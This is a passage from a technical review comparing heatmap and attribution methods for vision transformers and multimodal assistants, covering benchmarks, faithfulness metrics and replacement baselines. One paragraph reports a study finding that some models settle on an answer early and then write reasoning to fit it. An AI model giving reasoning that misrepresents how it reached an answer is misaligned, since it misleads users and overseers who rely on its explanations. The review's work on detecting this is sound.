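$$W_{ij}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\Big[\sum_h a^{\ell h}_{ji}\,\tilde f^{\,\ell h}_i\cdot\Delta^\ell_j\Big]_+}{\|\Delta^\ell_j\|}$$

Here $a_{ji}$ is the attention weight, $\Delta_j$ is everything the attention step adds to token $j$, and $\tilde f_i$ is the value vector of token $i$ after the head's output projection, minus the image average for image tokens or the text average for prompt tokens. Subtracting the average removes what all tokens of one kind share.

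VTRACE then divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\hat W$ and adds up paths of every length:

$$R=\hat W+\hat W^2+\hat W^3+\dots=(\mathbf I-\hat W)^{-1}-\mathbf I$$

The sum is finite because tokens contribute only to later tokens. If the knife's patches contribute 0.05 to "fork" directly and 0.5 to the word "knife", and that word contributes 0.6 to "fork", the patches' total contribution to "fork" is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. A token's score is its total contribution to the answer, multiplied by one plus what it received from earlier tokens. This factor could favour patches near the bottom of the image, since they come later in the list and can receive contributions from more tokens.

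The last step makes the image and text scores comparable. VTRACE masks the image alone, the prompt text alone, and then both together, and records how far the answer's log-probability drops each time. It uses Shapley values to divide the joint drop between image and text. If the drops are 2, 4 and 5 respectively, the image's share is ½(2 + 5 − 4) = 1.5 and the text's is 3.5, so VTRACE rescales the image scores to make up 30% of the total.

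The main test compared explanations of Qwen3-VL-8B's complete responses on six visual reasoning benchmarks. The seven competing methods were ReAGent, which replaces input tokens; HETA, which uses second derivatives; FlowTracer and IFR, which trace information through the network; attention rollout; AttnLRP; and FlashTrace, which follows a limited number of steps through the reasoning. The table shows the results for ranking only image patches and includes the two competitors that did best on average.

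| Benchmark | Insertion: VTRACE | Insertion: FlashTrace | Insertion: AttnLRP | Deletion: VTRACE | Deletion: FlashTrace | Deletion: AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.563 | 0.352 | 0.394 | 0.384 |
| MathVista | 0.662 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.311 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| MMMU | 0.665 | 0.618 | 0.612 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.419 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 | 0.583 | 0.593 | 0.378 | 0.429 | 0.413 |
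| MathVerse | 0.684 | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.296 | 0.341 | 0.360 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.309 | 0.358 | 0.324 |

VTRACE led on every benchmark. With image and text ranked together, its insertion score was on average 7.1% higher than the best competitor's on each benchmark, and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. It also led on a smaller Qwen model and on InternVL3.5-8B. Most of the gain comes from following the indirect paths. Removing them lowered the joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling of image and text lowered it only to 0.602. Other methods therefore rank image evidence low mainly because they miss these paths.

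These scores show what made the written text likely, but not whether that text describes how the model reached its answer. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that some models commit to an answer early and then write reasoning to fit it. VTRACE could correctly trace the word "badge" to a badge in the picture even if the model had settled on "officer" before writing any reasoning. A better check is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

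### What the maps show about hallucinated objects

Assistants sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, partly because they rely on word patterns learned from text. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measured how much each generated token depended on the image and found that only a small share depended on it strongly. In captions, the names of hallucinated objects depended on the image less than those of real ones.

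The image itself can also mislead the model. Chen and colleagues used EAGLE to study wrong yes-or-no answers on RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, and to find the regions that pushed the model away from the right answer. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. InternVL3.5 overlooked a spoon that a fork partly covered, and recognized it once the head of the fork was removed. Qwen2.5-VL mistook reflective areas for a mobile phone.

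On all three models, removing at most 10% of the regions corrected more than twice as many errors with EAGLE's ranking as with the best competitor's. This shows that the choice of region matters and that the errors don't come purely from language habits. The evidence that a particular region caused an error is weaker, because EAGLE searches for any removal that makes the right answer more likely, and an odd-looking gap in the image may have that effect by accident. The search also requires the right answer as input, so it can diagnose a known hallucination but can't detect a new one.

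A heatmap's plausibility does not always match the answer's correctness. Xing and colleagues sorted 100 examples by hand and found that assistants often failed at spatial and reasoning questions even when the heatmap covered the right region. Cambrian counted objects well, but its heatmaps often highlighted regions that people would not consider relevant. Some of these mismatches may come from faults in the heatmap method, and others may mean the model reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

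## Head-to-head tests of heatmap methods on vision transformers

Published comparisons of heatmap methods contradict each other. When Chefer and colleagues first compared Grad-CAM with rollout on ViT-Base, rollout was clearly better at both ranking important pixels and outlining objects. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM pointed to the object far more often than rollout did. The two tests used different versions of Grad-CAM and scored heatmaps on different criteria.

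### Thirteen methods on the same thousand images

Nishankar and colleagues ran every method on the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, an extension of ImageNet with exact object outlines, to explain the class each model predicted. The eight models were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 (which shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention), MaxViT-S (which alternates attention within local blocks and across a sparse grid), MobileViT-v2 (which is partly convolutional) and two sizes of EfficientViT (which uses linear attention).

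Six of the 13 methods use pixel gradients. Saliency takes the size of the gradient, and input times gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes their variance. Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP average gradients between a baseline and the image. Three slower methods hide parts of the image. Occlusion slides a blank square across it, RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the resulting class score, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the scores of partly hidden copies. The other four are Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, rollout and AttnLRP.

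On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM used the normalized input of the last block. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on this model, because the other transformers have no class token and use kinds of attention that AttnLRP's software has no rules for. The table gives the ViT-B/16 results, where sensitivity is the largest change in the heatmap across three slightly altered copies of the image.

| Method | Pointing game on boxes (higher is better) | Share of heat on exact mask (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
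|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | – | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | – | 1.42 |
| Saliency | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | – | 1.11 |
| Input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.31 | 3.29 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
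| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |

A random point scores well in the pointing game because the boxes cover 59% of the picture on average. Rollout, at 0.64, is hardly better than a random point. Even a fixed blob at the centre of the picture scores close to the maximum, according to *HiLRP*, a follow-up with the same first author.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the share of heat on the exact mask. Grad-CAM still leads on this measure for ViT-B/16, with 0.56 against 0.44 for the runner-up, so their results for this model do not support their conclusion that its lead in the pointing game comes largely from the boxes. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 in the pointing game, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the mask measure counts all the heat instead of one point and has a floor of 0.18. The exact-mask test covers only six methods,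 which do not include rollout or AttnLRP.

One step in the scoring may also favour Grad-CAM. The researchers took the absolute value of every heatmap before rescaling it, so strong evidence against the class counts the same as strong evidence for it. This can disadvantage methods that produce negative values, such as AttnLRP, but doesn't affect Grad-CAM, which already sets negative values to zero.

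Rollout was the most stable method by a wide margin, but its heatmaps are nearly flat. On a concentration scale where 0 means evenly spread heat, Rollout scored 0.13 and Grad-CAM scored 0.71. A completely flat heatmap would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Grad-CAM's stability score is uncertain. In a rerun on 100 images with a separate implementation, its sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94, although the paper describes both implementations as using the same layer.

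Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per image, averaged over all models, and rollout took 41 milliseconds on ViT-B/16, so speed is not a deciding factor between them either. Occlusion took 11 seconds and did not locate objects better.

### Rankings that change with the model

Methods that do well on one model can fail on another. These are the exact-mask scores for three of the methods. The random baseline is 0.18 in every case.

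| Model | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM fails on the linear-attention models. In the pointing game it scored 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on B2, which is below the random floor. VarGrad scored 0.92 on B2, so the model's output responds to the object. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to the lack of a final spatial feature map, but Nishankar and colleagues had checked that EfficientViT has one, with 7 × 7 cells. They attribute the failure to linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every cell and so evens out the final features. Over 20 images, the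 features' strength varied about half as much across the grid as in Swin-B.

To measure how well rankings carry over between models, the researchers correlated the models' pointing-game rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was only 0.17. Near-ties probably lower these figures. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods scored at least 0.92, so tiny differences determine their order.

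All scores come from a single random seed. This matters most for methods that add noise, such as VarGrad, whose average sensitivity of 73.5 on Swin-B comes from a few extreme images. The models also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark cannot separate the effects of architecture and size. With only eight models, its significance test can distinguish two methods only if their average ranks differ by more than five places out of eleven.

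### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks

Instead of averaging a channel's gradients, Grad-CAM++ gives every cell of the grid its own coefficient and adds up the positive gradients, each multiplied by its coefficient. With $D_2$ and $D_3$ as the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to cell $(i,j)$ of channel $k$, the coefficient is

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{D_2}{2D_2+D_3\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

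The trouble comes from the denominator. Suppose $D_2$ is 1. The coefficient is then 0.5 if the second term of the denominator is 0, 10 if that term is −1.9, and −10 if it is −2.1. A small change in the image can thus turn a strong positive weight into a strong negative one. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, which involves no such division.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens mainly under global attention, because every patch affects the class score through the same softmax and the terms in the denominator can cancel. With windowed attention, fewer patches interact and the denominator stays away from zero. The measurements fit this explanation. On Swin-B, which uses windowed attention, the two methods' sensitivities are 0.206 and 0.204. On ViT-B/16, which uses global attention, they are 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM.

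The mean exaggerates how unstable a typical Grad-CAM++ heatmap is. In the rerun on ViT-B/16, the median sensitivity was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst case 523. On MaxViT-S, which also mixes patches globally, Grad-CAM++ produced constant, and therefore useless, heatmaps for 78 of 100 images. The researchers did not measure the denominators, so the explanation is a plausible inference from where the failures occur.

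### A faithfulness score that measured noise

The benchmark's main faithfulness test did not distinguish between the methods. The test, faithfulness correlation, replaces 224 randomly chosen input values in each image, under half a percent of the picture, and records the change in the class score. It repeats this 20 times per image and correlates the changes with the total heat on the replaced values, so a good heatmap should give a high correlation.

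Every average was between −0.072 and 0.085. A test of whether the methods' ranks differed by more than chance gave p = 0.57, so the data are compatible with all methods being equally good. The scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would vary about as much, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23.

The heatmaps may still differ in faithfulness. *HiLRP* attributes the lack of a clear difference to the models' robustness, because masking often fails to change their predictions. Removing larger regions or using more repetitions might separate the methods better, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they used. A second measure, which removed 448 values at a time, came closer to separating the methods, but its p-value rose from 0.011 to 0.055 after correction for the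 number of tests. On this measure, RISE scored best on ViT-B/16 (0.089) and rollout scored worst (−0.120).

### Testing groups of pixels one at a time

Positive perturbation removes pixels from hottest to coolest and keeps them hidden. The image may already be unrecognizable before the cooler pixels are removed, so the test can miss their individual effect. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that avoids this problem, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*.

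1. Sort the pixels by heat and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten.
2. Add up the heat in each group to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group at a time with the image's mean colour, leaving the others visible, and record the drop $\Delta_i$ in the predicted class's probability.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If removing the hotter group causes at least as large a drop, add the difference in heat to the score. Otherwise, subtract it.
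5. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences.

With the groups numbered from hottest to coolest, the coefficient is

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }\Delta_i\ge\Delta_j\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have heat of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group is hotter than the other two and removing it lowers the probability more, so the differences in heat, 3 and 5, are added. The second group is hotter than the third but removing it lowers the probability less, so their difference of 2 is subtracted. Dividing by the sum of all three differences gives a coefficient of (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random heatmaps average zero.

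The coefficient uses the size of the heat differences but not the size of the drops. If the third group's drop were 0.051 instead of 0.10, the penalty would still be 2. Removing groups separately can also miss evidence that appears twice, because the model can rely on the remaining copy.

Wu and colleagues compared ten methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. The table shows the methods' average coefficients on ImageNet for three choices of $K$. ATTCAT combines attention with gradients of the token features.

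| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Relevance times gradient | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| LRP stopped at the last attention map | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Raw attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
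| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP to the input | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

Methods that use attention generally did better than methods based on gradients alone, but the best ones combined the two. Last-layer attention alone had a coefficient of 0.184. Including all layers raised it to 0.245, adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.378, and doing both raised it to 0.456. Results also depended on the number of groups, $K$. ATTCAT ranked sixth with five groups, but with 20 it nearly matched the leader.

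The study also casts doubt on the usual tests, because random heatmaps scored about as well as some published methods, and sometimes better. In one example, removing the hottest 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the heatmap was random or not, which left little for the rest of the test to measure. Rankings also changed with the order of removal. Integrated gradients did best on three tests that removed the hottest pixels first and worst on one that removed the coolest first. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes the same conflict between removal orders. One remedy it covers, ROAD, fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels so that the gap's shape reveals less information.

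The new coefficient correlated only weakly with the older measures, at 0.18 to 0.22, which shows that it measures something different but not that it is more accurate. A better argument in its favour is that it averages zero for random heatmaps.

### What replaces the missing pixels

Even in a simple model, the choice of replacement value can change which pixel ranks as more important. For a score of $3x_1+x_2$ with pixel values of 0.6 and 1, replacing the first pixel with black (0) lowers the score by 1.8, and replacing the second lowers it by 1. With grey (0.5), the drops are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second pixel ranks higher instead.

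Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a similar result for linear models. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all achieve the best possible deletion score when black replaces the deleted pixels, while saliency and SmoothGrad achieve it when random noise is added instead. The deletion rankings of more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 also depended on the replacement, and the researchers report the same instability on a vision transformer.

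Insertion rankings were more stable, but the reason is worrying: methods earned 80% of their score while the partly restored picture was still very unlike a normal photograph. The test may therefore reward heatmaps that quickly make the picture look normal to the model. Picard and colleagues found no standard replacement that both removed information well and kept the image realistic. They suggest generating an image that activates no features in the model's second-to-last layer, which improved the trade-off.

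Another option with a vision transformer is to mask attention so that the model ignores a patch completely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared this masking with three pixel replacements on breast MRI scans. The model encodes each slice of a scan with a vision transformer, combines the slices with a second transformer, and predicts no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The table shows deletion scores on 116 test samples (lower is better). Grad-SAM weights attention maps by their gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

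| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

When black replaces the patches, the best method is only 0.009 ahead of random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. Black lies far outside the range of values in real scans, so the model's confidence probably collapses no matter where the black patches are. With attention masking, the best method's lead over random grows to 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on the replacement, but the differences between the top two methods are well within their confidence intervals. The results show more clearly that a bad replacement can hide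 real differences between methods.

Their second warning is that class information can affect the comparison. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and plain rollout 0.413 (lower is better), but only Grad-CAM had information about the class. The researchers therefore averaged each class-specific method's heatmaps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, behind rollout. Rollout with gradients worsened to 0.409, about the same as plain rollout, which suggests that gradients had helped it mainly by adding class information. The evidence for Grad-CAM is less clear because using absolute gradients also changes how the method works. These results come from one model, which classified only 57% of the test samples correctly.

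### Localization against faithfulness on foot ulcers

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM located foot ulcers better than rollout but did worse on a faithfulness test. The model outlines ulcers in photographs, using a six-layer transformer between a convolutional encoder and decoder. Grad-CAM used the convolutional features, while rollout used the transformer's attention.

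On 200 images, 87.1% of Grad-CAM's heat was on the ulcer, compared with 10.2% of rollout's. Grad-CAM's highest point was on the ulcer in 95.9% of images, compared with 86.6% for rollout. Rollout scored higher on faithfulness, measured as the insertion score minus the deletion score (−0.069, compared with −0.116 for Grad-CAM). The difference in faithfulness is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small, at 0.15 standard deviations.

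Asare and colleagues conclude that rollout represents the model's computation more faithfully. The scores support this only weakly, because both are negative. A random order should score about zero on average if insertion and deletion cover the whole image and use the same replacement. Rollout may have scored closer to zero only because its heat was spread over the picture and its order was closer to random.

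The model's design is another reason for doubt. Image information can bypass the transformer through connections between the encoder and decoder, which rollout does not track. When Asare and colleagues trained the model without the transformer, it outlined ulcers just as well, scoring 0.808 compared with 0.804 for the full model. A heatmap of the transformer's attention may therefore leave out most of what determines the outline.

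### Why rollout wins some tests and loses others

Each column in the next table comes from a single set-up, so numbers can be compared only within a column. The ImageNet perturbation scores are from Chefer and colleagues.

| | ImageNet: positive perturbation (lower is better) | ImageNet: salience-guided coefficient (higher is better) | ImageNet-S: pointing game (higher is better) | Breast MRI: deletion with attention masking (lower is better) | Foot ulcers: share of heat on ulcer (higher is better) | Foot ulcers: insertion minus deletion (higher is better) |
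|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of Grad-CAM's features | attention weights | attention weights | patch tokens | patch tokens | convolutional layer | convolutional layer |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 0.114 | 0.93 | 0.336 | 0.871 | −0.116 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 0.245 | 0.64 | 0.413 | 0.102 | −0.069 |

Rollout beats Grad-CAM in both tests where Grad-CAM used attention weights, but loses in both where Grad-CAM used patch tokens. The difference between these versions of Grad-CAM probably explains only part of the conflict. When Bousselham and colleagues ran what appears to be the same perturbation test on ViT-B/16, switching from attention weights to tokens improved Grad-CAM's score by seven points, about half of the gap to rollout. But they took the tokens from layer 8, so the version that Nishankar and colleagues used might do better or worse.

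Other versions are also in use, as Wall and colleagues showed with their collection of heatmaps for one photograph. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) computes Grad-CAM at the normalization layer after the last block. That layer gives a blank heatmap in a model that classifies from the class token.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods, even on the same heatmaps. On the foot ulcers, Grad-CAM put far more of its heat on the ulcer than rollout did, but when the researchers thresholded the heatmaps and measured their overlap with the ulcer, rollout scored 0.053 and Grad-CAM 0.011. A heatmap can have nearly all its heat on a small part of an object and still miss most of the object's area. Chefer and colleagues measured overlap, which rewards covering the whole object, while the pointing game uses only the heatmap's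 highest point. A diffuse heatmap that is slightly warmer on the object can therefore score well on overlap and badly in the pointing game.

The choice of replacement for removed pixels could have affected the size of rollout's lead in the perturbation test, but it cannot explain Grad-CAM's win in the pointing game, which removes no pixels. The model probably didn't cause the conflict between the two ImageNet results, since both studies used a base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, though possibly with different trained weights. Model differences matter more in the medical studies, where the networks have parts that an ordinary vision transformer lacks. To separate the effects of the Grad-CAM version and the measure, researchers would have to run both Grad-CAM versions and rollout on the same trained model, using both the pointing game and the perturbation test.

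## Whether transformers give more faithful heatmaps than convolutional networks

Comparing architectures is harder than comparing heatmap methods, because the model changes along with the heatmap. A claim that transformers have better heatmaps can mean three things. The same method, such as Grad-CAM, may work better on a transformer than on a convolutional network. The best method for transformers may work better than the best method for convolutional networks. Or transformers may rely more on the object, so that an accurate heatmap covers more of it. No study establishes any of these as a general rule, though some results favour transformers under particular conditions.

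### Heatmaps under altered images

The broadest evidence for transformers comes from Daroya, Sun and Maji's *COSE* (2023). They applied seven heatmap methods to two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer design that borrows ideas from transformers. They trained every model on five image collections, including birds, flowers and satellite pictures.

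COSE combines two measures, both based on the similarity between two heatmaps. Consistency compares the heatmap of an image with that of an altered copy, using only copies that the model still classifies the same way. If the alteration moves the picture, as a flip does, COSE reverses the movement before comparing the heatmaps. Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the prediction changes, either because the image was altered or because the comparison uses an earlier checkpoint of the model. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, so a consistency of 0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.5 give 0.62.

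The table shows percentage scores averaged over the five collections. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred image instead of a black one, and guided integrated gradients uses a path designed to avoid noisy gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 68.7 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 60.7 | 59.3 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
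| Integrated gradients | 54.3 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| LIME | 58.0 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 50.6 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 58.6 |

The transformers have a higher average than the convolutional networks for every method, but much of the gap comes from ResNet-50's low scores. With Grad-CAM, ViT-B/16 leads ResNet-50 by ten points and ConvNeXt by five. With Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt beats both transformers on all five collections.

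The transformers' lead comes mainly from sensitivity. With Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the convolutional networks were slightly more consistent. Daroya and colleagues suggest that attention helps because it gives every patch access to the whole image, but they did not isolate this effect. Half of the models were also pretrained with self-supervision, using a different method for each architecture, which could affect how much their heatmaps changed later.

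The result also depends on the alterations, which included blur, changes of contrast and colour, rotations, shifts and flips. Daroya and colleagues used the same kinds of alteration during training so that the models would not be tested on unfamiliar images. Stronger changes of colour or sharpness lowered consistency and raised sensitivity, while stronger rotations and shifts made little difference.

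COSE does not test whether the highlighted region affects the prediction. A heatmap that keeps highlighting the object can be consistent even if the model relies on the background. The sensitivity measure can also penalize a faithful heatmap. For example, a small alteration may lower a class's probability from 51% to 49% and change the prediction, although the evidence is almost the same and the heatmap should hardly change.

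### Rollout against Grad-CAM on wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests faithfulness more directly, by removing pixels. It pairs each model with the explanation method it treats as most natural for that model: rollout for ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18 with added attention modules. In the main test, all four models were trained from scratch to recognize defect patterns in 64 × 64 pixel maps of semiconductor wafers. A second test used pretrained models that learned to tell good items from defective ones in MVTec AD, a set of product and material photographs.

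These are the deletion scores, where lower is better. The program set removed pixels to zero except where the table mentions blur.

| Test | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers: paired method | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.440 | 0.221 |
| Wafers: random order | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Wafers: RISE | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| Wafers: paired method, blurred pixels | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.693 |
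| Products: paired method | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.509 | 0.770 |
| Products: RISE | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.709 | 0.656 |

On the wafers, rollout on ViT-Tiny did far better than Grad-CAM on either convolutional network. But Grad-CAM on the same ViT-Tiny scored 0.492, about as badly as a random order, so the advantage came from combining rollout with the transformer, not from the transformer alone.

This control is less conclusive about Grad-CAM itself. The researchers took features from the last encoder layer, and their example heatmap is blank, as it would be if the final patch tokens had no gradient. They regard this as expected for a non-convolutional model, but a target layer before the last attention step might have worked better.

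RISE is a cleaner control because it needs only the model's outputs and works the same way on every architecture. Its scores were nearly equal on all four models, so the large gap came from the heatmap methods. RISE also did clearly better than rollout, but it required running the model on 4,000 masked copies of each image.

Resolution may explain part of Grad-CAM's failure. On such small images, Swin-Tiny's final grid has only 2 × 2 cells, while ViT-Tiny has 16 × 16 patches. In the published examples, ResNet-18's heatmaps had nearly the same hot spot in the upper left corner for all nine classes. Differences in accuracy matter less. ViT-Tiny was about ten percentage points less accurate than the convolutional networks when all classes counted equally, but it kept its lead in faithfulness on the 140 images that all four models classified correctly.

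The lead disappeared when blur replaced the removed pixels. The ranking reversed on the product photographs, where Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 had the best deletion score of the four pairs and rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst. But rollout overlapped most with the marked defects, with an IoU of 0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models.

That overlap does not show that ViT-Tiny relied more on the defects. With RISE heatmaps for all four models, ViT-Tiny had the lowest overlap, at 0.116, compared with 0.162 to 0.206 for the others. However, RISE's high deletion scores show that it was unreliable on these photographs, possibly because a blanked-out area can itself look like a defect and keep the predicted probability high. The product test also used only one training run per model, and ViT-Tiny was again the least accurate, so the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

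### Adding up evidence or accepting small sets

Models also differ in how they combine evidence, which can change a deletion score even when the heatmaps are equally good. To study this difference, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into 49 squares and searched for minimal sufficient sets of squares. A set is sufficient if the predicted class keeps at least 90% of its full-image probability when the rest of the image is blurred, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

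They then removed squares from each set one at a time and counted the partial sets that still gave at least 50% of the full-image probability. A high count means the model builds confidence gradually from many regions, and Jiang and colleagues call such a model compositional. They call a model disjunctive if it can classify the image from any of several small sets but loses confidence quickly when the set is incomplete.

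| Model | Sufficient sets per image | Squares per set | Partial sets above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

Ordinary transformers are more compositional than ResNets, and normalization had the largest effect on this. When Jiang and colleagues replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which scales each channel separately across many images, the count fell from 3,090 to 673 in a ConvNeXt variant and from 4,276 to 943 in a Swin variant. Their measurements suggest that a few strong channels dominate the prediction under batch normalization. Attention is not the main reason for the difference, since ConvNeXt has no attention and behaves like the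 transformers, while DeiT-S becomes much more like a ResNet when it learns from a convolutional network through distillation.

The size of the difference also depends on the background. With grey instead of blur, Swin-T's count of partial sets fell from 7,268 to 1,374, while ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T still had more, but the ratio between the two models shrank from about 24 to about 6.

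Suppose we compute a deletion curve by removing four equally important patches one at a time. An additive model gets a quarter of its score from each patch. A disjunctive model gives the full score as long as patches 1 and 2 are both visible or patches 3 and 4 are. For both models, the right heatmap gives all four patches the same heat, so the order of removal is arbitrary.

| Model and order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
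|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, any order | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disjunctive, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Disjunctive, order 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The heatmap is equally correct in every row, but the area under the deletion curve differs. A lower deletion score on one architecture can therefore reflect how its models combine evidence rather than a more faithful heatmap.

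Insertion scores on real models are consistent with this. Jiang and colleagues made heatmaps with iGOS++, which optimizes a mask, and scaled the scores so that a fully blurred image gives 0 and the full image gives 1. Batch normalization raised the score from 0.950 to 1.237 in the ConvNeXt variant and from 0.939 to 1.106 in the Swin variant. A score above 1 means that partly restored images often produced more confidence than the full image. The heatmaps may also have improved, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the heatmaps are better or the model needs fewer regions.

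Jiang and colleagues also tested iGOS++ heatmaps made for one model on another model. VGG-19's heatmaps scored 0.823 on ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T's scored only 0.651 on VGG-19. They infer that newer models also respond to most features that older convolutional networks use, but not the other way round. So two accurate heatmaps for the same picture can differ because the models use different evidence.

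### Larger models and human masks

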